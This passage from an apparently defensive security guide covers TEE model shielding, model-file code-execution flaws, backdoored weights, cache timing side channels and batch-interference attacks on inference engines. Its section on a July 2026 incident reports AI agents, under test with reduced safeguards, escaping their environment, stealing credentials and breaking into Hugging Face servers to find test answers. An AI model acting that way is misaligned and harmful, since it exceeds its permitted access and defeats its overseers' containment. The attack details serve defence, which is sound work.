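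The TEE, or the company, has to calculate *g(r)* for each mask in advance, because doing it during a request would save no time. The paper's reviewers worried that a busy device would run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues reply that the company can send new batches and that the device never reuses a mask. Reusing a mask would let an observer subtract one masked input from another and learn the difference between the two real inputs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes reliance on precomputed noise as a fundamental flaw and demonstrates an algebraic attack that combines several queries. An assessor should check how a product generates its masks, as well as whether the published design is sound.

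### Disguising the exposed weights

Most designs for language models still disguise the weights. Before the GPU receives a weight matrix, the TEE alters it in a way that the TEE can later reverse with little computation. TransLinkGuard shuffles the matrix's rows or columns. TSQP, according to the survey *SoK* (2026), keeps certain scaling factors in the TEE and does the 8-bit arithmetic on the rest of the device. ArrowCloak combines shuffling, scaling and an added pattern.

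Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the disguises in seven published designs are all special cases of one formula:

$$\tilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

Here *S* changes a small number of entries, *L* adds a pattern built from only a few independent directions, *D* multiplies each column by a number, and Π shuffles the columns. Each operation has to be simple, because the TEE would gain nothing from the GPU's help if reversing the disguise took as much work as the original multiplication. A completely random mask would hide the weights well but would take too much work to reverse.

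The formula mostly preserves each column's direction. Suppose a private column contains the numbers 3 and 4, and the corresponding column of the public model contains 3.1 and 3.9. Multiplying the private column by ten gives 30 and 40, which have the same ratio as before, so the column still points almost exactly the same way as the public one. Real columns have hundreds of entries or more, so an accidental match is unlikely. An attacker can therefore put shuffled columns back in order by comparing their directions with those in the public model.

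The added pattern *L* is harder to remove. Some designs change their disguise regularly so that an observer can't learn much about any one version. Zhou, Li and colleagues' attack, Collapse, exploits these changes by comparing at least four disguised versions of the same weights, finding the few directions in which the patterns differ, and subtracting them. It then estimates the remaining scales by comparison with the public model and trains the result on a small set of labelled examples, at most 1% of the original training data.

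Zhou, Li and colleagues report that Collapse produced accurate copies of models protected by earlier designs, including TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak's history suggests that these disguises can be short-lived. The paper that proposed it also introduced an attack on designs that only shuffle or scale columns. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reported a break of ArrowCloak in August, and Collapse followed in September.

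Two further operations that mix the rows and columns reduced the average accuracy of Collapse's copies to that of a black-box attack. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested this defence only against the existing version of Collapse, and they explicitly do not claim that it is secure in general. An attacker who knows about the new operations may find a way around them.

*Amulet* (2025) makes a stronger argument, offering an information-theoretic proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Such a proof would rule out attacks that use only the disguised weights, but not attacks that use the model's answers or exploit a mistake in the software that applies the disguise. Running a model with this protection takes up to 4.8 times as long as running it on an unprotected GPU.

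### Testing the right kind of copy

Most recent work on shielding doesn't measure adversarial examples. *TensorShield* (2025) measures security by the accuracy of the stolen copy and by whether an attacker can tell which examples were in the training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues count a theft as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's.

A copy can fail that test and still work very well for preparing attacks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with DarkneTZ, the original classifier had an accuracy of 56.6% on pictures in 100 categories, and the copy had 41.6%. The theft failed by the five-point standard, yet 95% of the adversarial examples made on the copy fooled the original. A less accurate copy can serve this purpose as long as small changes to an image push both models' outputs in the same direction.

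To test a shielded classifier, an assessor should build the best copy that the exposed parts allow, use the copy to make adversarial examples, and count how many fool the original. Repeating the test with a fully hidden classifier would show how much the exposed parts helped the attack.

### Keeping the whole network inside

Wilson and colleagues avoid having to choose what to expose by fitting an entire image classifier into the TEE of an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for devices such as robots. They replace each large weight matrix with two smaller ones, keeping these larger in the layers that affect accuracy most, and use processor instructions that handle four numbers at a time. A DeiT-Small classifier then takes 1.08 seconds per picture, down from 4.43 seconds in an unoptimised TEE. The device's GPU takes 1.02 seconds, which is so slow for a network of this size that the GPU version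 may have been poorly tuned.

In one reported adversarial test, 99.4% of attacks succeeded with white-box access and 60% with black-box access. The test used a different attack for each type of access, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much protection the trusted execution environment (TEE) adds. Even taken at face value, 60% is a high success rate against a classifier whose weights are hidden.

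To save protected memory, the implementation loads the compressed weights on the untrusted side of the device, then shares them with the TEE. The paper doesn't mention encrypting them. If they are readable, the device's owner can copy them before they reach the TEE.

Even if the classifier were perfectly shielded, the phone's owner could still query it. Zhang and colleagues found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked with on-device models returned only labels, but a label-only attack may need only a few dozen queries. On the attacker's own phone, those queries don't pass through a gateway that counts them or reach a global store where they can be compared with other users' queries. The company could have the TEE count queries and refuse further ones until the company's server approves, but this would make the app unusable offline.

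If the screening company wants a filter that runs on phones, it would do better to ship a separate classifier, built from a different public model and trained on different data, and keep the one that makes the final decision on its servers. Spammers could still learn exactly how to beat the phone filter, so the company would have to test how many of the images that beat it also pass the server's classifier.

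## Checking model files and code before loading them

The screening company built its classifier on weights that a stranger published. Loading a downloaded model can run code on the company's machine. If the publisher's code runs on the classifier's server, it can copy the finished weights, which gives the publisher white-box access without querying the classifier. The code could also raise the blocking threshold so that more spam passes.

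### How loading a model can run code

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the network, often some files for handling text, and sometimes Python code.

Many older weight files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions can call functions by name. Python follows the instructions as it reads the file, a step called deserialisation, so the file's author can include a call that runs a system command. Since version 2.6, the machine-learning library PyTorch has by default refused pickle files that call functions outside an approved list, but older versions and other programs may still run them.

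Some models need a network design that the loading library doesn't include, so the publisher supplies it as Python files. Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for models, uses the `trust_remote_code` setting in its libraries to control whether those files can run. The setting is off by default, and while it is off, the library should stop with an error instead of running the publisher's code.

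A value in a configuration file can determine which code the library loads, even though the file contains only text. Some configuration files also contain templates, which a template engine executes to arrange text. Converting a pickle file to a safer format is risky too, because the conversion program usually has to load the file first, which runs any malicious code in it.

Formats such as safetensors store only tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a network's weights. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so reading the file runs no code unless the reading program has a bug. The format doesn't make the configuration and Python files beside the weight file any safer, and the weights may still belong to a classifier that someone trained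 to let certain images through.

### A configuration file that loaded code

A flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, let a configuration file run a stranger's code even with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, to three design decisions:

1. The library copied every value in the configuration file onto an internal object, without checking the names against a list of permitted ones.
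2. One internal setting on that object selected the code for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. The developers filtered the public version of this setting when the library read a file, but not the internal version.
3. The library could download faster attention code from the hub. It treated any value shaped like a repository name as a request for such code, then downloaded and ran it without asking the user.

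The sources disagree about which versions are vulnerable. The vulnerability database entries, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, list every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says it affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that have the optional kernels package. Pluto's narrower range is probably more accurate because it comes from tracing the code. An operator who isn't sure whether a server has the kernels package should still treat any version before 5.3.0 as affected.

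Version 5.3.0 stops configuration values from reaching the vulnerable code and asks for consent before loading outside kernels, according to SecurityBrief UK. Hugging Face released it on 4 March 2026, but the public vulnerability record didn't appear until 24 May. During those eleven weeks, a tool that compares installed software with public records had no record to match. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

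Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over 27 weeks, but only 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. The smaller number is a better guide to exposure because the flaw requires both a vulnerable version and kernels. Both counts include repeated downloads by automated builds, and neither measures attacks.

To find this problem, Pluto Security recommends searching downloaded configuration files for a field named `_attn_implementation_internal`. Searching a company's programs for `trust_remote_code=True` would not reveal it, since victims could be affected even with that setting off.

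### A check in the wrong place

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, checked for custom code too early. Its download function read the repository's configuration to determine whether the model came with custom code, and stopped if it did and the user had not allowed it. Another part of the library later read the files again and ran any custom code it found. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains how code could get past the check whenever the two steps gave different results.

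| Flaw | Why the check missed the code |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The check and the loader worked out a file name differently, so the loader found a file that the check had overlooked |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The publisher changed the repository after the check but before the rest of the download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The check examined the model's repository when the code came from another one, or never ran because the model was already on disk |

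All three vulnerabilities affect versions before 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released at the end of April 2026. CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing, and in Zaban and Shani's tests the publisher had about 0.3 seconds to make the change. This short window gives users less protection when a model is popular. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, one change catches 0.035 of them on average, so a publisher who repeated it about 29 times could expect one victim.

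The repair moved the check into a function that, according to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), every custom module has to pass through. This suggests a general rule that a program should check permission when it loads code, and on the exact files it is about to load. A different file name, a late change or a copy already on disk then makes no difference. Every loader in a program needs this check, but in Transformers, `trust_remote_code` guarded the route for custom models and not the one for attention kernels.

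A well-placed check still can't protect a user who has already given permission. Zaban and Shani describe a related flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. Suppose the screening company read a model's custom code, found it harmless and turned on `trust_remote_code`. In some cases the library then fetched the newest version of the code, which might differ from the one the company had read. It printed a warning but ran the code anyway. The setting permits any version of the repository's code, although the company reviewed only one. Naming the exact version to download, known as pinning, prevents this.

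### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's own servers also have to process files from strangers. In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to break into them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents ran code on a server that processes datasets, collected credentials there and used them to reach several internal clusters over a weekend.

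The agents ran on OpenAI models. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they escaped the test environment and went looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI's later technical report lists what they reached:

- They ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one machine.
- They obtained production credentials and the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster.
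- They downloaded four private code repositories.

They also accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that they altered public models or datasets, and it found no tampering when it checked its published software packages.

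Hugging Face detected the intrusion by looking for unusual activity inside its systems. It uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig advises operators to check whether they would notice an application starting a container with elevated privileges, one of the steps the agents took.

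These agents wanted test answers, but an intruder with enough access to the hub who wanted to tamper with models might be able to replace both a model and the hash, or fingerprint, published beside it. A new customer who checked the model against that hash would find nothing wrong, but someone who had recorded the hash before the intrusion would notice the change.

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model without breaking into the hub. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform. Anyone with a publisher's credentials could upload a new version of that publisher's model under its trusted name. A model's popularity is also weak evidence that it is safe. Pluto Security describes a malicious repository that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.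 The count may include automated downloads, but it would still have made the repository look established.

### From download to production

An operator can avoid relying on any single library's check by treating every downloaded model as untrusted software. For the screening company, the procedure might be:

1. Pin the version. Record the full identifier of one version of the model, and of any separate repository that supplies its code. A label such as "latest" can lead to different files tomorrow.
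2. Verify the files. Compare every file with a hash from a source other than the download page, and check the publisher's signature if there is one.
3. Convert the weights to a tensor-only format on an isolated machine. It should hold no credentials and have no connection to the company's network, or to the internet once the files are on it. Delete the machine afterwards.
4. Scan the original and converted files. A scanner can list the functions named in a pickle file without calling them. It should also flag unexpected Python files, templates and configuration fields.
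5. Test the model's behaviour. Check that the converted model gives the same answers as the original, then measure its accuracy and robust accuracy.
6. Promote it to production. Sign the approved files with the company's own key, and have the production servers load only those files, with remote code disabled and no access to the public hub.

A signature should cover the whole folder. Let *H* be the hash function, *F* the files, *h* their expected hashes, *pk* the signer's public key and *s* the signature. The company accepts a folder of *n* files only if:

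$$H(F_i) = h_i \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Verify}(pk, (h_1,\dots,h_n), s) = \text{true}$$

The folder must also contain only files on the signed list. If the publisher signed only the weights, an intruder could add a Python file or change the configuration without invalidating the signature. Converting the weights changes their hashes, so the publisher's signature no longer applies and the company needs to sign the converted weights itself.

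In the Transformers attack, the model's configuration file named a separate repository that contained the malicious code. Pinning and signing alone would not have stopped the attack, because the model's folder could match its signature while the library downloaded the code from that repository. Cutting off internet access before loading the model would have prevented the download.

Isolation also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. In Pluto Security's demonstration, the code read cloud credentials and login keys from the victim's machine. A conversion machine that held no credentials or keys would have given the attacker much less. The same measures would have helped at Hugging Face, where code running on one server led to a wider breach through stolen service credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating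 whatever executes code and using short-lived credentials with few rights.

A small company may be tempted to skip this procedure for routine updates because it takes time. The company could automate the hashing, conversion and scanning, and keep human review for new publishers, custom code and unfamiliar configuration fields. The inference engine that runs the approved files may still have flaws, and the company needs trusted hardware to prove to outsiders which files a server loaded.

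### Backdoors in the weights

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key approved the files and that nobody has changed them since. That person may be dishonest, may have stolen the key, or may have trained the model on data that someone else poisoned. A scan for suspicious code won't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor contains no code.

A backdoored classifier behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger that its trainer chose. In the screening service, the trigger might be a small pattern of dots in the corner of an image, which makes the classifier permit any image that contains it. A spammer who knows the pattern can add it to every forbidden image and succeed on the first upload. The spammer doesn't have to test variations of an image, so a query budget doesn't slow the attack and a stateful detector has no sequence of trial images to find.

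Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Tests of robust accuracy may also miss it, because they usually allow only a tiny change to each pixel, whereas a trigger can completely change a few pixels. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, even if the triggers are very simple. A square of 4 × 4 black or white pixels has 65,536 patterns and fits into a 224 × 224 image in 48,841 places, giving about 3.2 billion combinations. At 1,000 images a second, testing them all on one picture would take 37 days. Real triggers often work in more than one place, which makes them easier to find, but they can also use colours, larger shapes or ordinary objects. Some backdoors respond to the deployment environment, so they may stay inactive on a test machine.

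The company can make a backdoor less likely by choosing publishers who document their training data. Further training on the company's own posts may weaken a backdoor or leave it intact. The company could also run a second classifier, trained by a different publisher on different data, on a sample of permitted posts and have a person review the disagreements. A trigger planted in one model probably won't work on the other, unless both publishers used the same poisoned data.

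## Separating users inside the inference engine

After checking its model files, the screening company has to run them, usually in one inference engine that all tenants share. Requests from different forums share memory and a scheduler, so one forum's request could change another forum's answer, reveal that forum's text or delay its response.

### What requests share

An accelerator spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can apply each weight to many requests at once, so engines process requests in batches. A fixed batch would have to wait for its longest reply. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang therefore use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after each token and waiting ones take their place. The engine must track which data belongs to which request as the batch changes.

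The accelerator's memory holds each request's key-value cache alongside those of other users' requests. Prefix sharing lets the engine reuse these stored results for a later request that begins with the same text. The match has to be exact from the first token, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. In the screening service, every request to the language model begins with the company's instructions, so the engine can process them once and reuse the results for every forum.

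Reuse makes replies start sooner. If a prompt has *n* tokens and the engine finds the first *m* of them in its cache, the time to the first token of the reply is roughly:

$$T \approx q + a(n - m)$$

Here *q* is the waiting time and *a* is the processing time per token. If 4,750 of 5,000 tokens are in the cache, the engine has only 250 left to process. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports a test of vLLM in which replies to cached prompts started about 4.5 times as fast. Anyone who sends a request can measure *T*, and *m* may depend on what other tenants have sent.

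### Wrong answers from overlapping requests

Ordinary tests send an engine one request at a time, so they miss bugs that appear only when requests overlap. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such bugs with GRIEF, a fuzzer (a program that searches for faults by trying many varied inputs). Each input is a timed list of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. All the requests are valid. GRIEF keeps the lists that strain the engine or produce odd results, then shifts their timing, adds or removes events, and splices parts of different lists together.

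A language model can give two answers to one prompt for harmless reasons, so GRIEF replays each suspicious case with random sampling turned off. It finds the first token where the replay differs from the original and compares their log-probabilities in the replay:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{replayed token}) - \log p(\text{original token})$$

If the original token was almost as likely as the new one, GRIEF treats the case as a near-tie and discards it. A large gap suggests that something other than the prompt affected the original answer.

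Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reports that the researchers had found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang by July. Developers had confirmed ten of them, and four had CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue. The paper came out in May, when the count was 15, but its breakdown by type adds up to 13:

| Failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
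| Corrupted data or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues examined one of the corruption bugs by giving a model school maths problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug. One problem asked how many baby outfits a woman had after receiving 24, then 48, then 15. The model answered 87 when the problem ran alone. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 all ten times. Its explanation was as fluent as before.

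An operator would probably blame the model for such an answer. The server reports no error, the reply looks normal, and people expect language models to make arithmetic mistakes. If someone sends the prompt again, the overlapping request has gone and the answer is correct, so the difference looks like ordinary randomness. To distinguish this fault from randomness, an operator needs a record of which requests ran together and when, so that engineers can replay the whole group.

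The attacker in this test could not control what the corrupted answers said. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed identical, so the bug was not copying words from one request to another. Brachfeld writes that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session, but that must refer to a different finding, which the paper's case studies don't demonstrate.

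If the screening classifier were a language model running in a shared engine, a bug like this could flip its verdict from "forbidden" to "permitted" without any change to the post. Testing robust accuracy by sending posts one at a time would never reveal the bug.

Slowdowns are easier to notice but can be hard to stop. In one test of vLLM, eight clients completed 3,618 requests, with a median of 12 milliseconds to the first token. Another client then sent a valid but processing-heavy request repeatedly, never more than one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the eight clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 19 seconds. The operating system kept pausing the engine's main loop, which serves every request, and the accelerator sat idle between steps. Limiting the number of requests would not have helped much, because the attacker sent so few. The gateway would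 have to restrict the settings that require heavy processing or count the processing time of each request against the caller's quota.

The SGLang crash involved adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model for one tenant. A particular mixture of requests for two adapters and the base model left the scheduler with a wrong record of which adapters it had loaded, and this eventually crashed the engine. The engine answered normally for a while before crashing, so its log gave little indication of the cause. GRIEF found the crash within about two minutes.

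These campaigns each ran for eight hours on a very small model, and a fuzzer can't prove that an engine has no other bugs. The findings still give an operator good reason to install engine updates quickly and to include overlapping requests from several test tenants in its own checks.

### Guessing another user's prompt from response times

A tenant can exploit prefix sharing even when the engine works correctly. Suppose the operators of a rival forum suspect that someone has submitted a particular text. They send the same text and measure how soon the reply starts. A fast start suggests the text was already in the cache.

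Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt whose first 95% was the same. They collected 250 response times this way and another 250 for completely new prompts. If *F(t)* is the share of replies that began within time *t*, their test measures the largest gap between the two groups:

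$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{shared}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\right]$$

Without caching, *D* should be close to zero. The researchers required a gap so large that it would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tests.

Timing tests detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them one customer's prompt sped up another customer's. At OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, this happened with a model that turns text into lists of numbers for searching, not with the chat model tested. Eight is a minimum, because the tests missed caching at DeepSeek, whose responses reported cache hits.

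At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues warned them, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its service before the paper appeared. The audit is now two years old, and providers may have changed their policies again. A customer can repeat the audit; a full test cost $1.69–8.44 at the time.

Confirming a guess about a prompt is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. To reconstruct a prompt, an attacker has to try possible next words one after another and detect when a single extra token is in the cache. Gu and colleagues could not do this reliably. Repeating a measurement did not help, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache.

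Other researchers have had more success in the laboratory. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks that recovered 89–99% of their targets with roughly 110–310 requests per token. At the lower rate, a post of 100 tokens would take about 11,000 requests, so a query budget gives some protection. Gu and colleagues doubt that one of these attacks, EarlyBird, would work on a real service, because its tests had no network delay and cleared the cache between measurements.

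The risk also depends on the model. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested EarlyBird on three models, with 467 possible first words. EarlyBird found the right word in 92% of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters but only 6% on one with 1.8 billion, because a small model processes text so quickly that caching saves little time. Another attack, OptiLeak, sends many guesses together and relies on the order of the replies, since SGLang serves the request with the longest cached match first. It succeeded on 68–82% of targets across the three models. Operators therefore can't assume that a small model or a noisy network will hide the cache.

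Any cache of answers can leak in the same way. The screening company might store its verdicts and return them immediately for exact copies of a popular meme. A forum could then learn from a quick verdict that another forum had received the same image. Yan and Zhang tested a cache that reuses whole answers for similar questions, and an attacker could tell 99% of the time whether someone had asked about a topic. The company could avoid this leak by delaying stored verdicts so that they take as long as fresh ones, which would still save computation.

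### What private caches cost

Giving each user a private cache removes the leak between users but forces the engine to process identical text again for each one. Chu and colleagues found that this delayed the first token by 2–9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8–39% on one with 70 billion. The cost depends on how often different users send the same text, which varied widely among three collections of prompts:

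| Prompts | Reused within one user's requests | Reused across users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7% | 25% |
| Multi-turn chats | 31% | 9% |
| Prompts for various tasks | 0% | 63% |

Private caches would keep most of the benefit for the second collection and none for the third.

SafeKV, a system built by Chu and colleagues, keeps new text private while checking it for personal information, then shares whatever passes. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses, a small language model checks what remains, and the main model checks the uncertain cases. In long conversations on DeepSeek-R1, private caches increased the time to the first token by 118%, while SafeKV increased it by 34%. In more than 94% of trials on average, an attacker could not reliably detect cached sensitive text.

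The remaining trials matter because SafeKV relies on recognising what is sensitive. A forum's unpublished announcement may contain no names or numbers and still be secret. As a second safeguard, SafeKV watches how each piece of shared text is used:

$$\text{reuse diversity} = \frac{\text{number of tenants that used it}}{\text{number of times it was used}}$$

If a few tenants repeatedly use the same text, the ratio falls and SafeKV makes the text private. An attacker with many Sybil accounts could keep the ratio high by sending one request from each.

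Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, counts guesses across all accounts. To find a secret word, an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same beginning. Once a sensitive beginning has had too many continuations, Mirage delays every reply to it so that cached text takes as long as new text. It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, so no burst of tokens reveals the delay. The engine still uses the shared cache, and in one test it handled about 1.6 times as many requests as an engine with private caches.

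Yan and Zhang tried three attacks on Mirage, and none succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. An honest user normally waited 150 milliseconds for the first token, but waited 418 milliseconds while the text was under attack. An attacker could therefore deliberately slow down other people's requests, although less severely than with the vLLM bug.

They also prove a lower limit on the number of queries an attacker needs. Let *H* be the secret's unpredictability in bits, *N* the number of guesses Mirage answers before it starts adding delays, and δ the most information, in bits, that a delayed reply still gives away. For an attacker who wants to be certain of the answer, the limit becomes:

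$$k \ge N + \frac{H - N}{\delta}$$

The strongest test put δ at about 0.06. For one word out of 467 equally likely words, *H* is 8.9 bits, and with *N* = 1 the limit is about 130 queries. Many attackers could send that many. The low success rates of real attacks are better evidence for Mirage than the proof is, though a cleverer attack might come closer to the limit.

A simpler option for the screening service is to share the cached instructions and keep everything after them private to each forum. All its tenants use the same instructions, which are not secret from one another, and their users' posts rarely begin with the same long passage. Engines can separate the tenants with a salt, a value for each tenant that the engine mixes into the labels of cached blocks so that other tenants' requests don't match them. *Governing the KV Cache* estimates from a simulation that adding the salt only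 where prompts diverge keeps 93% of the benefit of caching. In Chu and colleagues' test with one long set of instructions for every user, sharing only the instructions gave slightly faster replies than SafeKV.

### What packet sizes reveal

Someone watching the network between a forum and the service can't read the encrypted data, but ordinary encryption doesn't hide the size of each packet. Many services stream a reply as the model produces it. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals how many characters the token has.

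According to Zhou and colleagues, Weiss and others trained a language model to turn such sequences of lengths back into text. It reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses and identified the topic of 55%. If a provider sends several tokens in each packet, an observer learns only the total length of each group, according to *NetEcho* (2025). However, *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets, and it can identify a prompt's topic even when a provider groups tokens.

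An operator can pad every packet to the same size, which hides the lengths of tokens but uses more bandwidth. To hide the timing as well, the operator must send packets at fixed intervals or hold the reply until it is complete. Holding the reply leaves chatbot users waiting at an empty screen, but the screening company could easily accept the delay because a partial reply is useless to a forum.

Even then, the size of the response could reveal the classifier's verdict, since only permitted posts get a written reply. The company could pad all responses to one of a few standard sizes. But an observer who doesn't control the posts would learn little from the verdict alone, so padding may not be worth doing for an ordinary forum.

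### When other inputs change a verdict

A classifier normally gives an image the same label whatever else is in the batch, apart from small numerical differences. In some model designs, however, the rest of the batch can change the label.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. To keep the work evenly spread, some versions limit the number of tokens an expert may process from one batch. With *N* tokens in the batch, *E* experts, *k* experts per token and a slack factor *C*, the limit is:

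$$\text{capacity} = \text{round}\left(\frac{kCN}{E}\right)$$

When an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another expert. One user's tokens can therefore take places that another user's tokens needed.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) that an attacker could exploit this. They gave the language model Mixtral a batch of eight prompts with 12 tokens each, and limited each expert to 38 of the 96 tokens. One prompt asked for 1 + 1. They controlled the other seven and changed them at random, keeping the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After about 60 rounds, tokens from those seven prompts had filled one of the experts, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

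The test conditions were far from those of a real service. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit, so the researchers added one. They also filled the rest of the batch and placed the victim's request last, where its tokens had the lowest priority. The attack failed when they moved the request to the front or raised the limit to half the tokens in the batch. Randomizing the order of requests also stopped it, with almost no overhead.

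A later paper, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), goes further and describes an attack that recovers the full prompt of another user in the same batch. The attack works only with expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens from the whole batch. The GRIEF findings are more recent evidence that one request can change another's answer, but the cause there is a software bug, not the model's design.

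For a screening classifier with such a dependence, the evasion problem changes. The label is now *f(x, B)*, where *B* is the rest of the batch, and a spammer can leave the forbidden image *x* exactly as it is and look for companions such that:

$$f(x, B) \ne y$$

The image doesn't need an adversarial change, so a robustness figure for small changes doesn't measure resistance to this attack. A detector that looks for many similar versions of the forbidden image might also miss it, because the spammer can vary the companions instead. The same method could get someone else's harmless post blocked.

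Ordinary image classifiers can have a similar problem by accident. Many contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using averages. During training these averages come from the current batch, but a deployed model should use fixed averages saved from training. If a developer forgets to switch the model out of training mode, every image in a batch affects the scores of the others. An assessor can check for this by classifying the same images alone, in random batches and beside deliberately unusual images, and confirming that their scores barely change.

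### Flaws that expose the engine's memory

The engine's memory holds many tenants' prompts and replies, so a flaw that lets someone read it can expose all of them. The Hacker News reports such a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, which the security firm Cyera named Bleeding Llama. It affects versions before 0.17.1.

The flaw is in the code that reads GGUF files, a format for storing models. Each file lists the position and size of every tensor it contains. A safe reader checks that each tensor ends inside the file. With *o* as a tensor's starting position, *s* its size and *L* the length of the file:

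$$o + s \le L$$

Ollama did not enforce this check. If a file's stated data size was larger than the data it held, the program read past the end and copied whatever came next in its memory into a new model. An attacker could then have the server upload that model to a machine the attacker chose. The copied memory might contain passwords for other services, system instructions and conversations in progress.

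The attacker doesn't need to log in. The Hacker News reports more than 300,000 affected servers. That seems high for servers reachable from the internet, since it exceeds Censys's count of addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools.

Engines increasingly exchange data with other programs, and each connection gives an intruder another way in. LMCache, for instance, moves key-value caches to ordinary memory or disks so that several engines can use them. The llama.cpp engine's RPC server lets one machine run calculations on another's accelerator, and its documentation warns users never to run it on an open network. An intruder who reaches such a service bypasses the gateway, and one who can write to a shared cache may be able to change other users' answers.

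### Choosing how much to separate

The main options stop different failures, and none replaces prompt updates.

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private caches, with only the common instructions shared | Timing leaks between tenants through the cache | Repeated work when tenants send the same text |
| Authenticated and encrypted connections between internal servers | Outsiders reading or altering caches and commands | Managing keys and certificates; a small delay |
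| Unprivileged containers | An intruder in the engine taking over the whole machine | Setup work, and sometimes trouble with accelerator drivers |
| A dedicated accelerator and engine for one tenant | Other tenants' requests corrupting, timing or delaying that tenant's | Paying for idle hardware |

An unprivileged container runs the engine without administrator rights and with access only to the files it needs. This limits what an intruder can do after exploiting a flaw in the engine, but it can't keep tenants apart, because all their data is still inside one program. Similarly, authentication on internal connections keeps outsiders away from the cache server but doesn't stop a tenant's valid request from triggering a bug.

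The company could run a separate engine for each tenant on the same accelerator. This prevents mix-ups in the key-value cache, but each engine needs its own copy of the weights. The extra memory is trivial for a small image classifier, but two copies of a large language model may not fit. The engines still compete for the accelerator's time, so one tenant may be able to tell when another is busy.

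A dedicated accelerator provides the strongest separation and usually costs the most. A forum that keeps one busy 5% of the time would pay for 20 times as much computing as it uses. That could be reasonable for a forum where patients discuss their illnesses but wasteful for one about gardening. The classifier's verdicts affect every tenant and its weights are valuable to spammers, so the company could give it its own engine, separate from the language model and the adapters that tenants upload. The company could also fix the batch order and settings so that no caller can choose them.

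## Running the model in trusted hardware

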